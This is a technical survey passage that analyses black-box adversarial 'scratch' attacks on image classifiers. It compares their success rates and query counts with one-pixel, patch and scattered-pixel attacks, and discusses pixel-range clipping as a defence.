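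The experiment also differs from a scratch attack in how it searches. Projected gradient descent uses the gradient directly, so its success rate shows whether a well-informed attacker can find a successful change among those allowed, but not how many queries a black-box attacker would need. The formula also comes from a linear approximation, which should be most accurate for small changes, and setting ε to 1 allows the largest change possible. A saturated line across a photograph creates strong new edges, and a network may respond to these quite differently from what its gradient at the clean image would predict. Giulivi and colleagues suspected that curves work because they introduce patterns to which convolutional networks are sensitive, an effect the linear theory does not include.

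### Alignment with the gradient

Random subspaces are a convenient baseline, but nobody would choose one for an attack if a better one were available. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what makes a subspace better. Let η(X) be the gradient at a random image X, rescaled to length one, and let Π_V η(X) be the part of it that lies in the subspace V. They call V adversarially viable, with constants α and δ, if

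P(‖Π_V η(X)‖ ≥ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

This means that for all but a share δ of the images, the gradient's projection onto V must be at least α times as long as the gradient. If V is at right angles to the gradient, α is zero, and no change within V, however large, affects a linear classifier's score.

A random k-dimensional subspace contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, which for k = 27 is the 1.3% given earlier. Dohmatob and colleagues' lemma also implies that a random 27-dimensional subspace has at least a 93% chance of capturing at least half that amount, or 0.67%.

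An attacker can do much better if the gradients of different images tend to point in similar directions. Suppose the k main axes of the gradient directions' covariance matrix account for a share s of the total variation. The subspace spanned by those axes is viable for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). If s were 0.9, the subspace would contain at least half of the gradient's length for at least 87% of images. In experiments with small networks, including one that distinguished handwritten zeros from eights, Dohmatob and colleagues found that one axis accounted for far more of the variation than any other. Adding the pattern along that axis to unseen images fooled the networks at a rate that rose quickly with the pattern's strength.

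Given a viable subspace, they prove a lower bound on the share of images that an attack within it can fool. The bound holds only for smooth classifiers and for changes up to a maximum size that shrinks in proportion to α, which is a problem for very small subspaces. An attack in a random 27-dimensional subspace needs changes about 75 times larger than an attack on the full space, but the maximum size the theorem covers is 75 times smaller.

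### Subspaces that save queries

Several attacks apply the alignment idea by finding a small space that contains more of the gradient than a random one would. The information used to find that space has to come from somewhere other than queries to the target.

Yan and colleagues computed the gradients of a few reference models and searched for attacks along those directions. The resulting subspaces aligned better with the target model's true gradient than random subspaces did, and attacks within them failed less often. Against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the median number of queries fell from 222 with an earlier method to 96, and the failure rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%.

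Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spanning attack*, restricted changes to mixtures of unlabelled images, of which they needed fewer than 1,000. They proved that for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image according to the most similar training images, the smallest successful change is always a mixture of training images. The attacker doesn't have those images but can hope that similar ones span much the same space. Across the attacks and networks they tried, the restriction typically cut queries by more than half while raising the success rate.

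Tu and colleagues searched a compressed version of the image and expanded each trial change to full size, using either a neural network trained for the purpose or ordinary image resizing. Their method reduced the mean number of queries by at least 93% compared with ZOO. However, ZOO estimates the gradient one number at a time, so part of that saving comes from their use of random directions rather than from compression.

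Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*, applied the resizing trick to two attacks that use only the classifier's predicted labels. On networks trained to resist adversarial examples, it cut the number of queries by up to 28% for one attack and 76% for the other. They argue that the lower dimension only partly explains this, because resizing also groups neighbouring pixels and keeps the altered images closer to natural ones.

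Scratch attackers don't collect images or train reference models. Their only prior information is a guess that lines and curves in saturated colours tend to confuse image classifiers. If the guess is right, they still get the benefit of a well-chosen search space.

### Why a family of curves is different

None of the theorems above applies directly to the 2022 scratches, because scratches do not form a subspace. In a subspace, adding two allowed changes or scaling one always gives another allowed change. Adding two scratches gives two scratches, which may be more than the attack allows. Halving the numbers in a parameter vector leaves the scratch at full strength but moves it towards a corner of the image.

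This is partly an advantage. A 27-dimensional subspace is built from the same 27 patterns throughout the attack, and if these are all at right angles to the gradient, the attacker can't make progress. A curve can be drawn anywhere in the image, and it shrinks to a single pixel if its three control points coincide. The family of curves therefore reaches every one of the image's 150,528 dimensions, though only a small selection at once. The number of parameters understates how many different directions the attacker can try.

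A scratch attacker can't make up for poor alignment by increasing the strength, since the colours are already at their limits. In a subspace with weak but non-zero alignment, a large enough change defeats a linear classifier, but with scratches there may be no curve within the pixel budget that works.

### How common are the successes?

Some of the speed of scratch attacks may come from the share of scratches that work, rather than from gradients or dimensions. Suppose the attacker draws scratches at random and a share p of all possible scratches fools the classifier on a given image. If the draws are independent, the expected number of queries until one succeeds is 1/p, regardless of the size of the search space. If one in 40 scratches works, random drawing takes 40 queries on average, whether there are a thousand possible scratches or 10¹⁵. Cutting the number of parameters therefore helps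 a random search only if it removes a larger fraction of the scratches that fail than of those that succeed.

The 27-query median of Giulivi and colleagues gives a rough value for p. If every image had the same p and the search drew at random, p would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)²⁷ = 0.5,

which gives p ≈ 2.5%. The mean would then be about 40 queries, and practically no attack would reach the limit of 10,000. The actual mean over successful attacks was 302, and about 2% of the attacks failed. The images must therefore differ a great deal. A mixture in which 70% of images take 22 queries on average and 30% take 950 would have a median of 27 and a mean of about 300. This is only one of many mixtures that fit, and it would still need a few images on which scratches almost never work.

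The median also casts doubt on the original argument from gradient estimation. With 27 parameters, estimating the gradient one parameter at a time takes at least 28 queries, one for the starting point and one for each parameter. Half of the successful attacks had finished by then. If the CMA-ES part of NGO used the default batch size that Hansen recommends, which is 13 candidates for 27 parameters, the median attack ended on the first candidate of the third batch, after only two updates based on earlier results. For a typical image, the most plausible explanation is that successful scratches are common and the search soon finds one by chance.

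The number of queries an attack needs thus depends on how common the solutions are and how well the score guides the search towards them, as well as on the number of dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, provide formal evidence that dimension alone doesn't determine this number. They asked how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as someone who knows the classifier completely. The answer depends on how unpredictable the decision boundary is to an attacker who hasn't seen the training data. For a type of neural network that separates points on two concentric spheres, their lower bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on points in a plane, it grows in proportion to the number of training points, so an attack can need many queries even in two dimensions. These bounds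 apply to attacking a whole population of inputs with label-only queries, so they can't be converted into a number of queries per scratched photograph.

### How the score guides the search

For the harder images, where successful scratches are too rare to find by luck, the attacker depends on the score. The score is a useful guide if scratches with similar parameters have similar losses, because the attacker can then look near a scratch that almost worked. The search is also easier if the successful scratches form one large connected region, which it can move into gradually, rather than many tiny, isolated ones that it would have to hit separately.

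Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, found that successful adversarial changes of the ordinary kind, which alter the whole image slightly, are connected. They attacked the same image twice from different random starting points, then joined the two different successful changes with a quadratic Bézier curve. This curve is a path through the space of possible changes, not a line drawn on the image. They used the network's gradients to bend the path so that the points along it would also work. In 25 ImageNet cases, every intermediate point they tested fooled the classifier.

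That is encouraging for any method that improves a solution step by step, but it may not hold for scratches. Kim and colleagues could bend their path in all of the image's dimensions and had full access to the network. A path from one successful scratch to another that passes only through other scratches is much more constrained, and no comparable result exists for it.

Kim and colleagues' work suggests one practical advantage of a short parameter vector. They criticise evolutionary attacks that create new candidates by taking some pixels from each of two successful changes, because this tends to break up the patterns that made them work. Mixing two scratches this way would produce a pair of dotted lines. When differential evolution mixes their parameters instead, the result is always a complete curve, but it may lie far from both original scratches, and then their scores are a poor guide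 to how well it will work.

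## Legal and illegal pixel values: experiments in the image domain and the network domain

A network-domain scratch may have a red component of 5 even though the legal maximum is 1, while an image-domain scratch must stay within the legal range. Some of the highest success rates in the scratch literature come from the network domain, so it matters who could carry out such an attack and how much the wider range of values helps.

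### Where illegal values can exist

An ordinary colour image file stores each colour component as a whole number from 0 to 255. Before classification, a program decodes the file, divides each number by 255, and usually rescales the results to centre them near zero. With the standard scaling for ImageNet networks, a red component of 0 becomes about −2.1 and one of 1 becomes about 2.2. The network then multiplies and adds these numbers, which works just as well for numbers outside that range. If someone sets a red component to 5 after the division, rescaling turns it into about 19.7, and the network still produces a list of scores.

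An attacker who uploads a photograph can't use illegal pixel values, because the image file can't store them. Someone who paints a scratch on a traffic sign can't use them either, because the camera also produces numbers from 0 to 255. A network-domain attacker has to change the array between the decoder and the network, and anyone with that much access to the system could probably change the classifier's answer directly. A more plausible target is a service that accepts raw arrays instead of image files and doesn't check their range.

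Karmon and colleagues compared network-domain noise to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye, and Jere and colleagues suggested a laser or a malfunctioning camera sensor as examples. The laser is a doubtful example because a sensor that receives too much light saturates, and the camera records the affected pixels as 255, which is a legal value. The glare may well cause an error, but the attack would still be in the image domain. Network-domain values would require a fault in the camera's hardware or software that lets through numbers the format normally rules out.

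Strictly speaking, a legal value must also be one of the 256 levels that the file can store. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched over continuous values and then rounded each one to the nearest level. Rounding slightly weakened their attacks, so where necessary they restored the lost strength by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the network. *DMS* (2024) uses the network's gradient to decide how to round each value, so fewer attacks fail when the attacker saves the image.

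Rounding should rarely matter for scratches. It changes a pixel value by at most 1/510 of the range, while a scratch often changes it by a large part of the range. Giulivi and colleagues use only colour values of 0 or 255, which need no rounding. Jere and colleagues let image-domain scratches take any colour value between 0 and 1, so an attack that stopped as soon as the label flipped might occasionally have failed once the values were rounded for saving.

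### Why the limit matters most when few pixels change

Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and the most influential colour component in a mid-grey image changes that lead by 0.2 for every unit it moves. Without a range limit, an attacker can remove the lead by moving that component by 5. Within the legal range, the component can move by only 0.5, which removes 0.1 of the lead. The attacker then needs to change at least ten components, and more if the others have less influence.

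*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) shows how much an attack can weaken when its images are clipped, meaning that every value beyond a limit is replaced with that limit. The paper adapts DeepFool, a white-box attack that treats the network as roughly linear and steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary, to change as few pixels as possible. Against VGG-16 on ImageNet, this version fooled the network almost every time while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Clipping the altered images afterwards reduced the success rate to 13%, and clipping inside the search loop instead gave no improvement.

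SparseFool, the attack by Modas and colleagues, keeps pixel values within the legal range from the start. It changes the most influential value first, and if that value reaches the end of its range before the label flips, the attack leaves it there and moves on to the next. Modas and colleagues point out that attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image hardly need this constraint, because few of their values leave the range and clipping those has little effect.

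Clipping also makes the change smaller than the attacker intended. For attacks that add random noise, *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) gives a way to scale the noise up so that it has the intended size after clipping. Scaling can't help a saturated scratch because its colours are already as extreme as they can be.

Some published attacks did not keep pixel values within the legal range. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) reports that DPatch, a patch attack on object detectors, never clipped its patches to that range, so they "do not correspond to actual perturbed images". Lee and Kolter tested DPatch and their own patch against YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. Without an attack, YOLOv3's mean average precision, a standard score for such networks, was 55.4 out of 100. DPatch reduced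 it to 9.2 unclipped and 39.6 clipped. Lee and Kolter's patch reduced it to 0.25 unclipped and 13.8 clipped.

These figures probably overstate the effect of clipping. The unclipped patches were always 120 by 120 pixels and in the top-left corner, while the clipped ones had to work at random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels.

### The same square patch in both domains

Karmon and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, though they used square patches and had full access to the network. Their first experiment was only in the network domain. They attacked Inception-v3 with 299 by 299 pixel images from ImageNet and confined the noise to a 42 by 42 pixel square near a corner, about 2% of the image. For each random combination of image, target class and location, they followed the network's gradients for up to 10,000 steps. Each step raised the target's score and lowered the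 score of whichever class currently scored highest.

In 79% of these trials, the network predicted the target class with at least 90% confidence. It ranked the target first in 91% and gave a wrong answer in 98%. The paper gives the number of trials as 100 in one place and 110 in another. Moving a patch by a single pixel usually brought back the original label with high confidence.

The researchers ran their image-domain test on a second kind of patch, which had to work on many images and in many locations. They sampled a new image and a new location at every step of the search. For the image-domain version, they also clipped the patch to the legal pixel range after each step. They made patches for 14 target classes in each domain, then placed every patch in the bottom-right corner of 100 new images.

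| Result on new images | Network domain | Image domain |
|---|---|---|
| Target class, with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class ranked first | 89% | 74.1% |
| Any class but the original | 100% | 78.9% |

The patches in both columns had the same size, position, test images and targets, so the gap of 15 to 21 percentage points is mostly a fair measure of how much the legal range lowers the success rate of an attacker who can use gradients. The legal patches still made the network give a chosen wrong answer about three times out of four on images not used to design them.

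The choice of target class strongly affected results in the image domain. The baseball patch gave "baseball" an average score above 0.9 for most of the original classes, while the average score for "volcano" stayed below 0.5 for all of them. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture, such as a baseball's surface, than one that depends on overall shape. If so, targeted success rates from experiments with different target classes are hard to compare, even within one domain.

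### The headline results for scratches

The 2020 version of the paper by Jere and colleagues opens with targeted success rates of 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10, both against ResNet-50. Its abstract doesn't mention the domain. The ImageNet figure belongs to four network-domain curves, whereas two curves with legal colours reached 70% and took far more queries. It would be easy to conclude that the legal range costs an attacker nearly 30 percentage points, but the two attacks had very little in common:

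| | Network-domain attack | Image-domain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches | 4 curves | 2 curves |
| Aim | Targeted | Untargeted |
| Position | Fixed beforehand | Chosen by the search |
| Colour | Separate for every pixel, any value | One per curve, from 0 to 1 |
| Numbers to search | 3M for M pixels | 20 |
| Search method | CMA-ES | Differential evolution |
| Success rate | 98.77% | 70% |
| Queries | About 11,640 | About 30,472 |

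Several of these differences favour the network-domain attack regardless of the range of pixel values. It used twice as many curves and could choose a colour for each pixel, while the image-domain attack used one colour for each curve. However, the network-domain attack was also targeted, which made its task harder. The two sets of results therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from illegal values.

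The query counts seem to conflict with the idea that a shorter parameter vector saves queries. If the four fixed curves covered 400 pixels, the network-domain attack searched over 1,200 numbers, yet it needed well under half as many queries as an attack that searched over 20. This doesn't refute the idea, because the network-domain attack had the advantage of unlimited colour values, but it shows that a short vector can't make up for every other disadvantage.

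The results for two straight lines on ImageNet are less useful because the paper's text gives success rates of 60% and 30%, while its table gives 33%.

Jere and colleagues tried to combine a fixed position with legal colours, but failed. The search often got stuck in local minima, where the scratch had not yet fooled the network but no small change of colour improved it. They therefore let the search move the scratches in the image domain.

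The 2019 measurements indicate how much the fixed scratches depended on illegal values. The overwhelming majority of the scratch values lay outside the legal range, and the mean L2 norm of a successful scratch against ResNet-50 was 165. Since no legal value exceeds 1, a legal scratch covering m pixels has a norm of at most √(3m). Even a pure white scratch over 5% of a 224 by 224 image, more than any of the tested scratches covered, would have a norm of only about 87, just over half the measured mean.

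A legal mark in a fixed place can still work. The legal patches of Karmon and colleagues were all tested in the same corner and usually succeeded. But each patch covered 1,764 pixels, several times as many as a typical scratch, and the attackers had gradients to guide them. A black-box attacker drawing a thin line has neither advantage, so if the line is in an unhelpful place, moving it helps more than any choice of legal colour.

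### Removing the limit from movable curves

The CIFAR-10 comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of the pixel-value range. In both domains, Jere and colleagues let the search choose each scratch's position, gave each scratch a single colour, and used differential evolution. In the network domain, they relaxed the limits on the colour values.

| Scratches on CIFAR-10 | Image domain | Network domain | Effect of removing the limit |
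|---|---|---|---|
| 1 curve | 66.25% | 52.18% | −14.1 points |
| 2 curves | 86.5% | 68.25% | −18.3 points |
| 3 curves | 92.06% | 75.77% | −16.3 points |
| 1 straight line | 61.1% | 63.49% | +2.4 points |

With curves, the attack succeeded less often in the network domain than in the image domain, even though the network domain allows more pixel values. Every legal scratch is still available there, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often. Differential evolution, with a limited number of queries, missed successful scratches in this larger space that it could find in the image domain.

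One likely reason is that legal colours are rare in the larger search space. If each colour component can range over an interval three times as wide, only 1 in 27 randomly chosen colours is legal. With three independently coloured curves, the chance that all nine components are legal drops to about 1 in 20,000. The search must then either return to the legal colours or find illegal ones that work equally well. Widely scattered colours also make differential evolution take large, erratic steps.

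The targeted objective may add to the problem, since it weights a fall in the logarithm of the original class's score 50 times as heavily as a rise in that of the target's. Lowering the original class's score from 0.001 to 0.000001 improves the objective by 345, while raising the target's score from 0.01 to 0.5, which would usually complete the attack, improves it by only 3.9. With unlimited colours, a search could keep improving the objective by making the scratch more extreme, even as the network classified the image as some third class. Legal colours limit this. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the pattern for curves.

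The straight line fits this explanation less well. Its success rate rose slightly without the limit, perhaps because a line has only seven numbers and the search could handle the larger space. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance. With 1,000 attacks in each group, its standard error would be about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The differences for curves would be far outside that margin.

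Removing the limit had helped Karmon and colleagues with their patches, because they could calculate which direction to move each value in, and a larger range let them move it further. An attacker who has to find good colours by trial and error also uses more queries on colours that don't work when the range is larger.

On CIFAR-10, attacks using three movable curves with legal colours succeeded 92.06% of the time, about five points below the 97.20% in the abstract. Having to produce a real image file therefore lowers an attacker's success rate much less than the ImageNet comparison suggests, at least on small pictures with ten classes.

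### Clipping as a defence

A service can block network-domain values by clipping its input just before the network, or before any rescaling. Each value v becomes

min(1, max(0, v)),

so a scratch with the colour (3.2, −1.5, 0.4) turns into one with the colour (1, 0, 0.4). An ordinary image passes through unchanged because all its values are already legal. Clipping therefore has no cost in accuracy, unlike median filtering or JPEG compression, which alter clean images too.

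Jere and colleagues found that clipping restored the correct label for 70% of the out-of-range attacks on CIFAR-10 and 66% of those on ImageNet. The other attacks often still worked, presumably because clipping doesn't erase a scratch. In the example, it leaves a bright red curve much like the marks image-domain attackers draw on purpose.

About 21% of the network-domain attacks on CIFAR-10 stayed within the legal range, so clipping has no effect on them. Out of 100 successful attacks, about 79 would have illegal values, and clipping would restore the correct label for about 55 of those. About 45 of the 100 images would still have the wrong label.

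Rejecting out-of-range input would stop all 79. The check is trivial, and it works even when the network's behaviour doesn't show where the problem is. Karmon and colleagues tried to locate the problem from that behaviour. They adjusted altered images along the gradient until the network returned to the original class, then found the square region with the largest total adjustment. That region overlapped the patch in only 0.15% of network-domain cases and 5.4% of image-domain cases.

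Clipping and range checks only help against an attacker who needs illegal values. An attacker who queries a service that clips its inputs sees scores for the clipped scratch and can adapt to them. Clipping might even make the search easier. If the attacker samples colour components evenly from −1 to 2, clipping sets two-thirds of them to exactly 0 or 1, the saturated values that Giulivi and colleagues chose for their curves. Those curves failed on only about 2% of ImageNet photographs. A service that accepts only ordinary image files already enforces the range when it decodes them, but it remains exposed to such scratches.

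## Scratches against pixel and patch attacks: success and queries

A failure rate of about 2% is hard to judge without results from other attacks on the same kind of network with a similar budget. The two scratch teams compared their curves with attacks that change a single pixel, a square patch, or pixels scattered anywhere in the image. If a short parameter vector is what keeps the number of queries low, attacks with longer vectors should need more queries, but only some do. Part of the reduction in queries shown in the published tables comes from how the researchers calculated their averages.

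### One scratch against one pixel

Jere and colleagues considered the one-pixel attack their closest rival because it also uses differential evolution. They trained VGG-16, a 2014 convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a single curve in a legal colour. The attack succeeded on 75.79% of the images within 2,500 queries. Higher query limits raised this only to 83.7% and then 84.7%. For the one-pixel attack, they quote a 5.63% success rate with a limit of 20,000 queries.

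The curve covered 3.78% of the image and the rival attack 0.1%, or about 39 pixels against one in a 32 by 32 image. The extra area could explain much of the gap. When Su and colleagues let their attack change three pixels instead of one, its targeted success rate against one CIFAR-10 network rose from 19.82% to 40.57%. They also list an older local-search attack that fooled a VGG network 97.98% of the time by altering about 30 pixels anywhere in the image. That attack used fewer pixels than the scratch, though it had the easier task of an untargeted attack.

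The two figures quoted for the one-pixel attack come from different experiments. The 5.63% is its targeted success rate on the original CIFAR-10 test images (its untargeted rate was 31.40%). The targeted rate is the right one to use because the CIFAR-10 scratches were also targeted. The 20,000 is an average number of queries, not a limit, and Su and colleagues measured it on a noisier set of CIFAR-10 images. Their basic settings, 400 candidates for 100 rounds, allowed 40,000 queries. Another version of their paper gives a targeted rate of 6.00% with 300 candidates and 50 rounds, or 15,000 queries. The scratch attack used fewer queries, since its limit was much lower than any of these figures, but nobody measured an eightfold saving.

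Scratches fooled AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, on every image within 50,000 queries, while the one-pixel attack fooled it on 16.04% of images. Jere and colleagues describe the query limit as the same for both attacks, although the one-pixel settings allowed at most 40,000 queries.

This scratch attack did better than the one-pixel attack even though it searches over ten numbers rather than five, so a smaller search space can't explain its advantage.

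### Three scratches, a patch and 400 free pixels

The 2022 experiments matched the pixel budgets much more closely. Giulivi and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three scratches that could cover up to 399 pixels in total and covered 332 on average. They took their patch results from *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) and ran the scattered-pixel attacks themselves.

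Sparse-RS is a family of attacks based on random search. The attacker alters the current attempt at random, submits it, and keeps the new version only if the margin loss falls. The rivals differ in what they alter and how:

- The any-pixel attack from Sparse-RS starts with 400 random pixels, each in one of the eight extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them and recolours an equal number of others. In the settings of Croce and colleagues this share starts at 15% and shrinks to 1.5%, so an attack on 400 pixels would swap 60 at first and 6 near the end.
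- Patch-RS, also from Sparse-RS, starts with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels made up of randomly placed coloured squares. Each step either moves the patch or repaints a square inside it. The moves and the squares become smaller as the search goes on.
- PatchAttack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, to place patches from a ready-made collection of textures.
- LOAP adjusts a patch's colours and position with the network's gradients. Croce and colleagues adapted it to the black-box setting by estimating the gradients from queries.
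- SimBA changes one colour component of one pixel at a time, up or down, and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls. Giulivi and colleagues stopped it after 1,200 steps, because 400 pixels have 1,200 colour components. It could spread those changes over as many as 1,200 pixels.

All but SimBA had a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Allowed change | Success rate | Mean queries, as printed | Median queries, as printed |
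|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, estimated gradients | 20 × 20 patch | 40.6% | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| PatchAttack | 20 × 20 patch | 49.0% | 5,722 | 5,280 |
| Patch-RS | 20 × 20 patch | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| SimBA | 1,200 colour components | 71.3% | 500 | 457 |
| Scratches | Three curves, 399 pixels | 97.9% | 302 | 27 |
| Any-pixel | 400 pixels anywhere | 99.9% | 154 | 25 |

(The scratch paper prints 49.6% for PatchAttack, but Croce and colleagues give 49.0%.)

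Scratches had a success rate 18 percentage points higher than the best patch attack. The any-pixel attack succeeded slightly more often than scratches and used about half as many queries on average, though the median was almost the same. However, it needs 2,000 parameters, five for each pixel, while three scratches need 27.

Giulivi and colleagues attribute their success to the "greatly reduced search space", especially in comparison with Sparse-RS. That explanation fits the patch results, since a patch takes 1,200 colour values and two coordinates to describe, but not the any-pixel results, where Sparse-RS needed fewer queries than scratches despite having 74 times as many parameters. Giulivi and colleagues call the any-pixel comparison unfair to scratches because scattered pixels are less restricted. This is a fair point about success rates, but the restriction was supposed to save queries.

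The SimBA result is hard to interpret. SimBA was designed to keep the L2 norm of its changes small, not to change few pixels, and it got roughly an eighth of the other attacks' queries. Giulivi and colleagues argue that the setup favours SimBA because it could change three times as many pixels. But an attack that can try each change only once has little chance to correct a bad start.

### What the query averages count

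An attack that fails more often can have a lower average query count when the average includes only successful attacks. When Giulivi and colleagues reduced SimBA's limit to 150 colour components, its mean fell to 73 queries, the lowest of any attack in their ImageNet experiments, because it succeeded on only 12.1% of the images and those were the easy ones.

All the scratch averages leave out failures in this way, but the patch averages include them, so the table puts two different quantities in the same column. Croce and colleagues say they calculated their patch statistics over all 500 images so that attacks with different success rates could be compared. LOAP's median of 10,000, the query limit, could hardly have come from successes alone.

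A failed attack submits all 10,000 queries before giving up. If s is the success rate, the mean over all images is

s × (mean over successes) + (1 − s) × 10,000.

For the three scratches this gives

0.979 × 302 + 0.021 × 10,000 ≈ 506,

against 2,808 for Patch-RS. The scratch attack needs between a fifth and a sixth as many queries, not a ninth as the printed averages suggest. The correction also works in the other direction. Removing the failures from the Patch-RS average leaves about 953 queries per successful attack, compared with 302 for scratches.

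The medians are more reliable than the means. Only about 2% of the scratch attacks failed, so including them barely changes the median of 27 queries. The corresponding median for Patch-RS is 438, so on a typical image the advantage of scratches over patches is larger than the means indicate. The two teams may not have used the same photographs, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

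The correction makes scratches look worse against the any-pixel attack. The any-pixel mean rises only from 154 to about 164 queries, so scratches use about three times as many queries per image instead of twice as many.

### With only 50 pixels

Giulivi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a budget of 50 pixels, which they spent on a single scratch. Its success rate was 55.8%, against 83.9% for the any-pixel attack. The printed averages nonetheless favour the scratch, at 866 queries to 1,899. If both cover successes only, as the paper's definition implies, counting the failures reverses the order:

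0.558 × 866 + 0.442 × 10,000 ≈ 4,903 for the scratch,
0.839 × 1,899 + 0.161 × 10,000 ≈ 3,203 for the any-pixel attack.

The any-pixel attack appeared to need many queries because it kept querying on difficult images and succeeded. The scratch attack usually failed on those images, and its average query count excluded failures.

The average of 1,899 queries probably doesn't include failed attacks. If it did, the 16.1% of attacks that failed would contribute 1,610 to it, leaving only 289 from the successes. But the reported median for this attack is 906. If the median also covered all images, about a third of the images would be successes that took at least 906 queries, and these alone would contribute more than 289.

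The gap is even wider in the original any-pixel experiments. *Sparse-RS* (2020), the extended version of the paper, reports a 94.6% success rate for 50 pixels on ResNet-50, with a mean of 1,176 queries and a median of 150 over all correctly classified images. Excluding failures, the mean would be about 672, below even the scratch's 866. It isn't clear why the attack did so much worse when Giulivi and colleagues ran it, but they may have used different settings or harder images.

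| Attack on ResNet-50 | Numbers to choose | Success rate | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scratch, 50 pixels | 9 | 55.8% | 4,903 |
| Any 50 pixels, run by Giulivi and colleagues | 250 | 83.9% | 3,203 |
| Any 50 pixels, run by Croce and colleagues | 250 | 94.6% | 1,176 |
| Three scratches, 399 pixels | 27 | 97.9% | 506 |
| Any 150 pixels, run by Croce and colleagues | 750 | 100% | 359 |
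| Any 400 pixels, run by Giulivi and colleagues | 2,000 | 99.9% | 164 |

With 150 pixels, the any-pixel attack never failed and needed fewer queries on average than three scratches with well over twice the pixel budget. The any-pixel attack's median of 49 queries was higher than that of the scratches, though, so scratches may still need fewer queries on easy images.

An attacker who has many images and needs only one success should focus on those easy images and give up early on the rest. Half of the successful 50-pixel scratch attacks, or 27.9% of all attacks, finished within 75 queries. Stopping every attack at 75 queries would take at most 75/0.279, or about 269, queries per success. The any-pixel attack, as Croce and colleagues ran it, succeeded on half of all images within 150 queries, so stopping at 150 would take at most 300 queries per success. The two attacks are about equal for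 this attacker, despite the large difference in their overall means.

### The same pixels with a different search

Croce and colleagues also tested other black-box methods that could change any 50 pixels of an image, against the same ResNet-50 and again with 10,000 queries. ADMM, which looks for any successful change and then tries to shrink it, succeeded on 8.8% of the images. Two methods that estimate gradients succeeded on 29.0% and 38.0%, and random search succeeded on 94.6%. In all of them the attacker has to choose 50 positions and 50 colours, so the number of parameters and the set of possible images are essentially the same. The search method alone therefore made a difference of up to 86 percentage points.

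Su and colleagues saw something similar with only five parameters. On the noisier CIFAR-10 images, differential evolution found a successful pixel for 63.53% of the pictures that they gave to VGG-16, while random guessing found one for 15.57%. (Their paper is inconsistent about whether random guessing had 100 tries per image or the same 80,000 as differential evolution.)

Why does random search cope with so many parameters? Croce and colleagues analysed a simplified case, a linear classifier with two classes and d inputs that are each 0 or 1. The attacker may change k inputs and swaps one of them at a time. Suppose it is enough for all k to be among the m most damaging inputs, and i of them already are. A swap makes progress if it drops one of the k − i poor choices and picks up one of the m − i good ones not yet in use. The probability of this is

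(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k).

Adding up the expected waiting times shows that the attacker needs, on average, fewer than

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

queries. With d = 50,176 and k = 50, this is about 3,000 queries if the 50 choices must all be in the top tenth, but only about 600 if the top half will do. If d and m both double, the bound hardly changes. What matters is the proportion of inputs that are good enough, not their total number. Real networks aren't linear and pixels have colours, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the earlier estimate that successful scratches are common on most images.

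### How shape limits an attack

The search method doesn't fully explain the scratches' advantage over patches. LOAP, a patch attack with full access to ResNet-50's gradients, succeeded on 82.2% of the images, less than 3 points above Patch-RS and well below the scratches, which used only scores. More successful patches may exist, since gradient methods can miss good solutions. When Croce and colleagues changed 50 free pixels, their random search also beat the white-box methods. The results vary by network too, with white-box patches reaching 98.3% against VGG-16 and Patch-RS reaching 87.8%.

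The curved shape is also not enough by itself, since most of the scratches' lead over patches appeared only with a better search method. With a random search modelled on Sparse-RS, three scratches succeeded 83.6% of the time, only about 4 points more than Patch-RS.

One possible reason for the order of patches, scratches and scattered pixels is how much of the network's early processing each one disturbs. ResNet-50's first layer applies its filters to windows of 7 by 7 pixels. A 20 by 20 patch overlaps windows at 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Three separate horizontal scratches of 133 pixels overlap windows at about 2,900 positions, and diagonal ones at more. For 400 pixels scattered at random the figure is about 16,200, out of roughly 50,000 positions in the whole image. (The network uses only every second position in each direction, which leaves the proportions about the same.)

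This would also help to explain the poor result with 50 pixels. A single horizontal scratch of that length affects only 392 positions, compared with about 2,400 for 50 scattered pixels. Giulivi and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that such short scratches don't have room to form the patterns that confuse the network. Colour may also matter, since each scattered pixel can have its own colour while a scratch has just one. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

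Scattered pixels have done better at targeted attacks as well. Jere and colleagues found that targeted scratches with legal colours made no progress on ImageNet after several hundred rounds of evolution, so they switched to untargeted ones. With a limit of 150 pixels and 100,000 queries, Croce and colleagues' any-pixel attack made ResNet-50 output a randomly chosen wrong class for 95.6% of the images. Half of the images took no more than 6,960 queries.

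### Newer attacks and newer classifiers

Researchers now treat scratches mainly as an early example of a sparse attack, which changes few pixels. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists the 2019 scratch attack next to the one-pixel attack, then lists later methods that place patches with reinforcement learning, rearrange existing pixels or choose replacement pixels from a synthetic image.

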